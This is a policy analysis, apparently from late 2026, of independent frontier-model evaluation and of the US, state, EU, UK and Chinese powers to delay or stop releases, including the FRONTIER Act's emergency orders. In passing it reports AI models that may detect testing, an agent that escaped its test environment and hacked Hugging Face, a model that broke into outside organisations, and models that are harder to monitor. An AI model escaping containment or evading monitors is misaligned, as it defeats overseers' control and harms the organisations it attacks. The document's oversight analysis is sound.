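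In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. It said that a model can do damage inside the company developing it long before then, that many risks depend on the company's procedures, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. It proposed letting outsiders work inside the company with the same access as employees.

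Anthropic and OpenAI both announced something of this kind within weeks. They had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Their arrangements are quite different:

| | Anthropic, announced 15 October | OpenAI, announced 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
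| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish, but Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information |

The details of METR's position come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. METR refuses payment as a general policy, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. It can afford this policy because it recently raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

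METR's work at Anthropic has already produced information that a test of the finished model could not. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it put its best estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

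The public still has to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was at least allowed to describe what was missing and say whether its conclusions depended on it.

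Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic block the whole publication, but the company redacted nothing. They had seen only the risk report, so there was less to redact. Assessors with deeper access tend to know more but can prove less of what they know in public.

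OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

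The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for anyone who wants a warning before release. If Transluce finds something alarming in an unreleased model, it can tell the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the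 programme overall but does not accept that it fulfils Altman's pledge.

Both arrangements are much better than ten days with a finished model. Anthropic's gives outsiders a fuller view, while OpenAI's brings in more organisations with different methods. But each company chose its own assessors, and an earlier warning from METR is still relevant. Because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR told readers not to mistake its evaluation for "robust formal oversight". The new terms partly solve that problem, but an assessor who finds a danger still has no power to delay the release.

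### A judgment with a date and conditions

No assessment can establish that a frontier model is safe for everyone, for every purpose, from now on. A good one can support a narrower statement. For the hospital example, with invented details, it might read as follows:

"Testers had three weeks with a version of the model without safeguards and the best tools available on 1 December. The model took over a poorly defended copy of a hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts and a well-defended copy in none. Two expert teams spent 800 hours attacking the public version and found no way to make it help with such attacks. We consider the remaining risk acceptable for a hosted release. This judgment lapses after three months, or sooner if the developer allows fine-tuning, adds tools that let the model work for much longer, or learns of a serious jailbreak."

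Officials could use the evidence even if they disagreed with the conclusion. They would also know that the evidence does not cover publishing the weights, and they would know which events should lead them to reassess.

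## Who can stop a release today?

If an assessment convinces officials that a model should wait, their power to delay it depends on the country. China requires companies to get clearance before they open a chatbot to the public, but its regulator mostly looks for forbidden content. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a dangerous model and can fine the developer for refusing. The US government has no law written for this purpose, so it asks companies to wait, and they know it has already used export controls against one of them. The British government can only ask companies to wait.

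| | What developers disclose, and when | Who assesses | Who can delay or withdraw a model | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Voluntary access up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | The National Security Agency and others, for hacking ability | Nobody under the 2026 order, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | None under the order, and limited court review of export controls |
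| California and New York | A published safety framework, and in California a report with each new model | The developer | Nobody | Ordinary courts, if the state seeks a fine |
| European Union | Notice once training passes a set size, and a safety report by release | The developer, sometimes outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission | A hearing, then the EU courts |
| United Kingdom | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The AI Security Institute | Nobody | Not needed |
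| China | A security assessment and filing before public launch | The developer or a firm it hires, then the regulator | The internet regulator | Administrative review and courts |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides it is above the threshold. Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company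 and the government choose together. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, with officials helping to pick the members.

The 30 days run only until the partners get the model, although people often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. A developer and the government could in theory agree never to release the model more widely. The same article cites press reports that the administration first planned on 90 days and shortened the period to satisfy the industry. Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, but less than half of the nine weeks that a thorough assessment might take.

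A company can ignore all of this without breaking the law. By its own terms, the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under it. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute and predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory version.

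The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow, because they cover only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through growing a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. In practice, a model that is very good at one is often good at the other, and officials with access to it could test both, but the order does not direct them to. Anthropic's June promise is broader, since it covers any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security.

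The order does not cover persuasion or military advice either. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, which leaves them to judge what they buy.

### A framework that the public cannot read

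The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessing only hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date.

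The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to read the vetting plan. It applies only to closed models, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open ones. That exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model and so only a review before release could work. The exemption may matter little while the best open-weight models trail the closed ones, since officials will already have seen similar abilities in a closed model.

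The White House's testing framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because publishing it could reveal what the NSA knows about hacking and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, so a company could safely know how to apply, how soon officials must reply, and what happens if the two sides disagree.

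It is also unclear which office a company should contact. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the commerce secretary lead the work jointly, and the White House has put no single office in charge, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a worsening dispute between Cairncross and Bessent over how involved the Treasury should be.

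### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Instead, it began with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and gave their names to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". 高 reports that officials had to approve each partner. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all these statements.

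The delay lasted twelve days and took place before the framework existed. The government has not explained what officials were looking for or whether they found it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

Delaying GPT-5.6's wider release was still a much better way to intervene than restricting Fable 5. No business had built GPT-5.6 into its products, so nobody lost a service they relied on, and OpenAI lost less than two weeks of wider sales. Collingridge's advice to act while mistakes are still easy to correct applies well here, and a short delay before launch needs less evidence to justify than a recall.

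### Is it a licensing system?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees with Ball on this despite coming from a different political camp. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. He also worries that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or delay a model that competes with a company in which the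 president's family has invested. Conner presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

The administration says that companies take part voluntarily and that officials want time to secure American systems. The text of the order supports this.

An ordinary licence involves a legal ban on acting without it, known conditions, an official who decides whether to grant it, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. OpenAI faced no legal ban and had no published conditions to meet. But officials decided when it could launch, and the company had reason to fear a penalty after what had happened to Fable 5.

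The best evidence for Conner and Ball's view came later, in September, when a senior administration official defended a request to test new models before Britain did by saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) takes the remark from Politico. A policy that applies to every new model sounds more like a requirement than an invitation. According to 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance and thinks a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

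The Fable 5 case supports the theory less well than Conner suggests, because Anthropic had let US officials test the model before launch. If the officials also approved the release, as a person close to the company claims, the lesson for other developers is that cooperating does not protect them, which is a different threat from punishment for refusing to cooperate.

Companies may also comply because they benefit from doing so. Just Security argues that the leading developers gain a say in the rules and in who gets early access, while smaller rivals are excluded. The law firm A&O Shearman quickly advised its clients to approach the agencies and position themselves as trusted partners.

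For now, the government seems to control the timing of some major releases in practice without having a legal right to do so. The clearest test would be for a company to release a powerful closed model against the government's wishes, but no company is publicly known to have tried since the order.

Agreeing to a government request can be worse for a developer than needing a licence, because it leaves the company no decision to challenge. A licence applicant can usually read the conditions, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. Export controls are also hard to challenge, because the 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies. A developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, is looking for cases under the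 First Amendment, which protects free speech, and asks who apart from the AI companies could bring them. He expects national security to make such cases hard to win.

The arrangement is also a weak protection for the public because it depends on companies continuing to agree. If one refused in an emergency, the model would already be spreading while officials looked for a statute that let them intervene.

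### California and New York

State laws rely on disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously injured. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

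Developers also have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are the closest thing SB 53 has to an early warning, but the law gives the state no power to stop a release, even if it learns that a company is about to release a dangerous model.

The law still lets the attorney general sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks a commitment in its framework, such as by skipping a promised test. A frontier developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about an hour. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons, a rule like this would have required an explanation but would not have prevented the change.

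New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that ban, so neither state can block a release.

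The White House wants to get rid of laws like these. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and the administration considered using federal grants to press states to abandon them, according to 高. OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace the state laws. Anthropic opposes replacing them with anything weaker.

### The European Union's powers

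The EU has the most explicit legal power over dangerous frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

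The Act leaves the details of how to do this to the code of practice. A developer that signs the code promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time of release. In some cases the full report can come up to 15 business days later. The developer therefore decides whether to release the model and informs the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

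The Commission's own powers are in three articles of the Act:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", as the text in the European Commission's *Article 93* puts it.

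Requests under Article 93 are enforceable, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. Developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, according to the passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These rights include an explanation of any measure and normally at least ten working days to respond, though officials can act first in an emergency. The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, which can also cancel or change a fine. Anthropic had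 no such process before it received the Commerce Department's letter.

### What Europe has done since August

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a separate set of amendments, postponed rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The current frontier models are too new to qualify for this later deadline.

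Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations and fines work. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the regulation covers, including technical access to models, the choice of experts and the company's right to see the Commission's file. A draft of the regulation would have let the Commission demand source code and model weights, according to CMS, a law firm. That access would let European testers examine a version of the model without safeguards.

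The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had not asked every developer, because it was already in close contact with some (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

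A few weeks before these requests, it came to light that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By November, the Commission was asking about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether the EU was affected (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

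The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission can reasonably reply that the duty to notify can begin during training and that its guidelines expect developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. Those duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release, but no court has decided the point. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, which may be true only if the Commission's reading is right.

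The Commission has not announced any fines, model restrictions or model withdrawals under these powers. In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also objected that the strictest duties rest on what developers report about themselves. Checking those reports requires staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Without more staff, the Commission would probably depend on the developer's own evidence when deciding whether to restrict a model.

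Three months of questions is slow compared with the hours the Commerce Department took to send its letter to Anthropic. The delay comes partly from procedures that protect developers from mistakes. The Commission could move faster under the emergency exception, but only if it knew enough about the danger to justify using it.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 under another name, has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Developers let it test their models before release because they find its work useful and want to be seen as responsible. This arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence about frontier models, including the independent tests of Mythos Preview.

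In September 2026, it turned out that this access also depended on Washington. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan reports that a British official confirmed the request and that Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

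A short American head start is defensible, because officials want to fix US systems before more people learn what the model can do. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the institute might notice a danger that American testers miss. Losing early access also removes an independent check on both the companies and the US government. Britain has no legal remedy, because neither company had a duty to share the model. Britain could pass a law requiring testing before a model goes on sale there, but a developer could then launch later or not at all.

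### Filing and security assessment in China

China has required clearance before public release since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

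The provider, or a firm it hires, first tests the model against a national standard. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (including subversion, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography), discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

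The provider then submits the results to the regulator's local office, where officials can test the model with their own questions before the file goes to Beijing. The procedure is formally a filing, but it too works as a licence, because the provider cannot lawfully open the service until the regulator accepts the filing. Chinese companies do at least know the standard they have to meet. After launch, the authorities can order a provider to suspend its service. The company can ask for an administrative review or sue, but few would want a public dispute with the regulator.

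These tests would not reliably catch the dangers that worry Western governments. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still be very good at finding flaws in a hospital's software. The standard has no test that compares what an attacker can do with and without the model. A 2024 technical document that preceded it advised developers to watch for help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, but set no threshold for either. The Measures also do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they have limited effect on open weights published for users abroad.

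China requires government clearance before launch, and its companies have kept releasing models close to the frontier. That is some evidence against the claim that any approval system would ruin a competitive AI industry, though an approval process for biological or hacking risks would need longer and more difficult tests.

### One dangerous model, five governments

Suppose an American company plans to launch a closed model next month. Outside testers find that it could help a trained biologist plan an attack and that its safeguards are easy to get past. The model's hacking ability is just below the NSA's threshold. The company disagrees with the testers and wants to launch anyway.

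The executive order would not apply, but officials in Washington could ask the company to wait, as they asked OpenAI, or use export controls again on doubtful legal grounds. California could read the company's report at launch and sue if the company broke its own published rules. The British institute could warn the company if it had been allowed to examine the model. The Chinese regulator would have a say only if the company wanted to offer the model in China, and it would test for something else.

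The European Commission could do the most. It should already have a notice that the company had trained the model, and it could demand the test results and request that the company restrict the model. But the company might argue that the Act does not apply until launch, so the Commission might have to wait until then to act with confidence.

Even then, it could remove the model only from the European market. Someone elsewhere could keep using the model to plan an attack, and a disease that began outside Europe could spread to Europe.

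## What should a legal power to stop a model contain?

A statute could give the US government the clear power it lacked in that invented case. Its drafters would have to decide whom the power covers, what triggers it, what evidence officials need, who decides, which measures officials can take, how long those last, what ends them and who reviews them. These choices depend on each other. For example, officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence if their order expires in a few weeks and a judge can examine it quickly.

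### Three bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require the largest developers to hire licensed private inspectors. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models.

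The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has had no publicly reported progress since.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), the oldest of the three, would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before deployment. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the bill. Its last listed action is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

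None of these bills is law, and AI safety legislation in general made little progress that autumn. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties were negotiating a further bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under that bill, the commerce secretary could have requested proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track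 two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Larger companies have more duties:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
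| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The secretary's emergency power covers all three tiers, but officials might not learn about a small company's dangerous model until the public does. A small company has no verifier to warn them, and it can publish its report on the day it launches the model.

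The 10^26 threshold counts later training as well as the original run, so it includes some of the work that makes a model better at reasoning. It would probably still miss a small, capable model like OpenAI's o1-mini. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Which dangers count

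The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

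This definition fits biological weapons well but hacking less well, because the harm from hacking may be spread across many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model to break into 500 hospitals and each break-in caused $10 million in harm, the total would be $5 billion, but officials might have to treat the break-ins as one incident before they could act.

The bill's definition omits persuasion. This is sensible for a power to stop releases, because no test score clearly justifies stopping a persuasive model, and it makes the bill easier to defend against free speech objections. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out most American military use. Even without that exclusion, it probably wouldn't cover a model that helped an officer choose the wrong target, because a human approved the attack.

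The definition's wording on public availability could support either side in a case like Fable 5. Anthropic argued in its defence that other public models could find the same software flaws. One part of the definition covers only help that is "not publicly available", which favours that defence. Another part exempts information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model, which counts against the defence. Congress should specify whether a model's help still counts as dangerous when a rival model already offers it. It probably should not count, because stopping the new model would prevent very little harm.

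### Licensed private verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license private inspectors, called independent verification organisations. A verifier would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, and would examine models used only inside the company as well as those on sale. It would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

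Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, developed the idea behind this arrangement with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies have to hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025, in which a developer that earns a certificate gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. The main argument for both is that private bodies can pay for scarce experts and can change their tests faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. This argument is strong because tests of frontier models go out of date quickly.

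The weakness is that each company chooses its own verifier. Few companies would qualify as very large, so a verifier with two clients could lose half its income if it displeased one of them. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent. A safer design would have the under secretary assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

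The bill would also let victims sue verifiers only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection from lawsuits, probably nobody would take the job, since a single catastrophe would cost far more than any verifier could pay. But the protection removes a reason to be careful, so the threat of losing the licence has to replace it. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had recommended sufficient fixes and the developer had ignored them.

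A more basic problem is the standard that verifiers would apply. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers have no special skill in judging benefits, and that judgment belongs to someone accountable to the public. The standard can also excuse obvious carelessness. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass even if a $100 million safeguard could cut the chance to 0.1% and reduce the expected harm by $9 billion. Congress should require any safeguard that prevents much more harm than it costs, as Shavell's model implies.

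### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule that official. An order could apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, or only while certain safeguards are missing. Officials could have used such an order to block hacking requests to Fable 5 while leaving the model available for everything else.

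The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and present its views, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings and the facts that support them. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts.

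Every order must state the conditions for ending it. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. If a developer asks for the order to be lifted, the secretary must answer within 14 days. This would be a considerable improvement on Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which had no expiry date.

The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. However, the secretary or someone the secretary appoints runs the hearing, so the department judges its own decision. A court can normally review the order only after it becomes final.

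Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised use of export controls. But a future secretary could rely instead on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that section 8 does not apply. An informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 would also be hard to challenge, because a company that agrees to wait has no reason to sue.

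### A dangerous finding ten days before launch

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model on day 10. On day 0, its verifier finds that the model can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to get past. If everyone acts reasonably quickly, section 8 could work like this:

| Day | What happens | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
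| 0 | The verifier makes the finding | None |
| 2 | After repeating the tests, the verifier decides that the risk is imminent | None |
| 5 | The verifier refers the matter to the secretary | 72 hours after its decision |
| 6 | The secretary consults the under secretary and notifies the developer | None |
| 8 | The secretary rejects the developer's proposed fix and serves a provisional order | None |
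| 10 | The launch does not take place | – |
| 11 | Congress has a copy of the order | 3 days after the secretary issues it |
| 18 | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 48 | The secretary upholds the order | 30 days after the request |
| 50 | The secretary issues a final order, and the developer can go to court | Before the provisional order lapses on day 53 |
| 140 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it | 90 days |

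The process could start too late, because the bill does not require a verifier to test each model before launch. A verifier that reports every six months might not examine this model in time. Even if it does, the 72 hours start only when it decides that the risk is imminent, so it could spend two weeks repeating its tests without missing a deadline. It might also doubt that the risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which could mean that the model is about to become available or that someone is about to attack.

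A delay is most dangerous once a referral reaches the secretary, because the bill sets no deadline for acting on it and does not require a reply. If the secretary did nothing by day 10, the developer could lawfully launch the model. It could even move the launch up to day 6, since a referral does not block a release. State attorneys general who had signed up for copies of referrals would know about the danger, but the bill gives them no power to prevent the launch.

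A slow hearing could also leave no order in force to stop the model. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the secretary cannot issue a final order before ruling on the request. If that ruling comes after day 53, the provisional order will have lapsed, and the secretary can issue another only if the facts have materially changed. This gives the department a strong incentive to meet its deadline, but the public would bear the risk if the department missed it.

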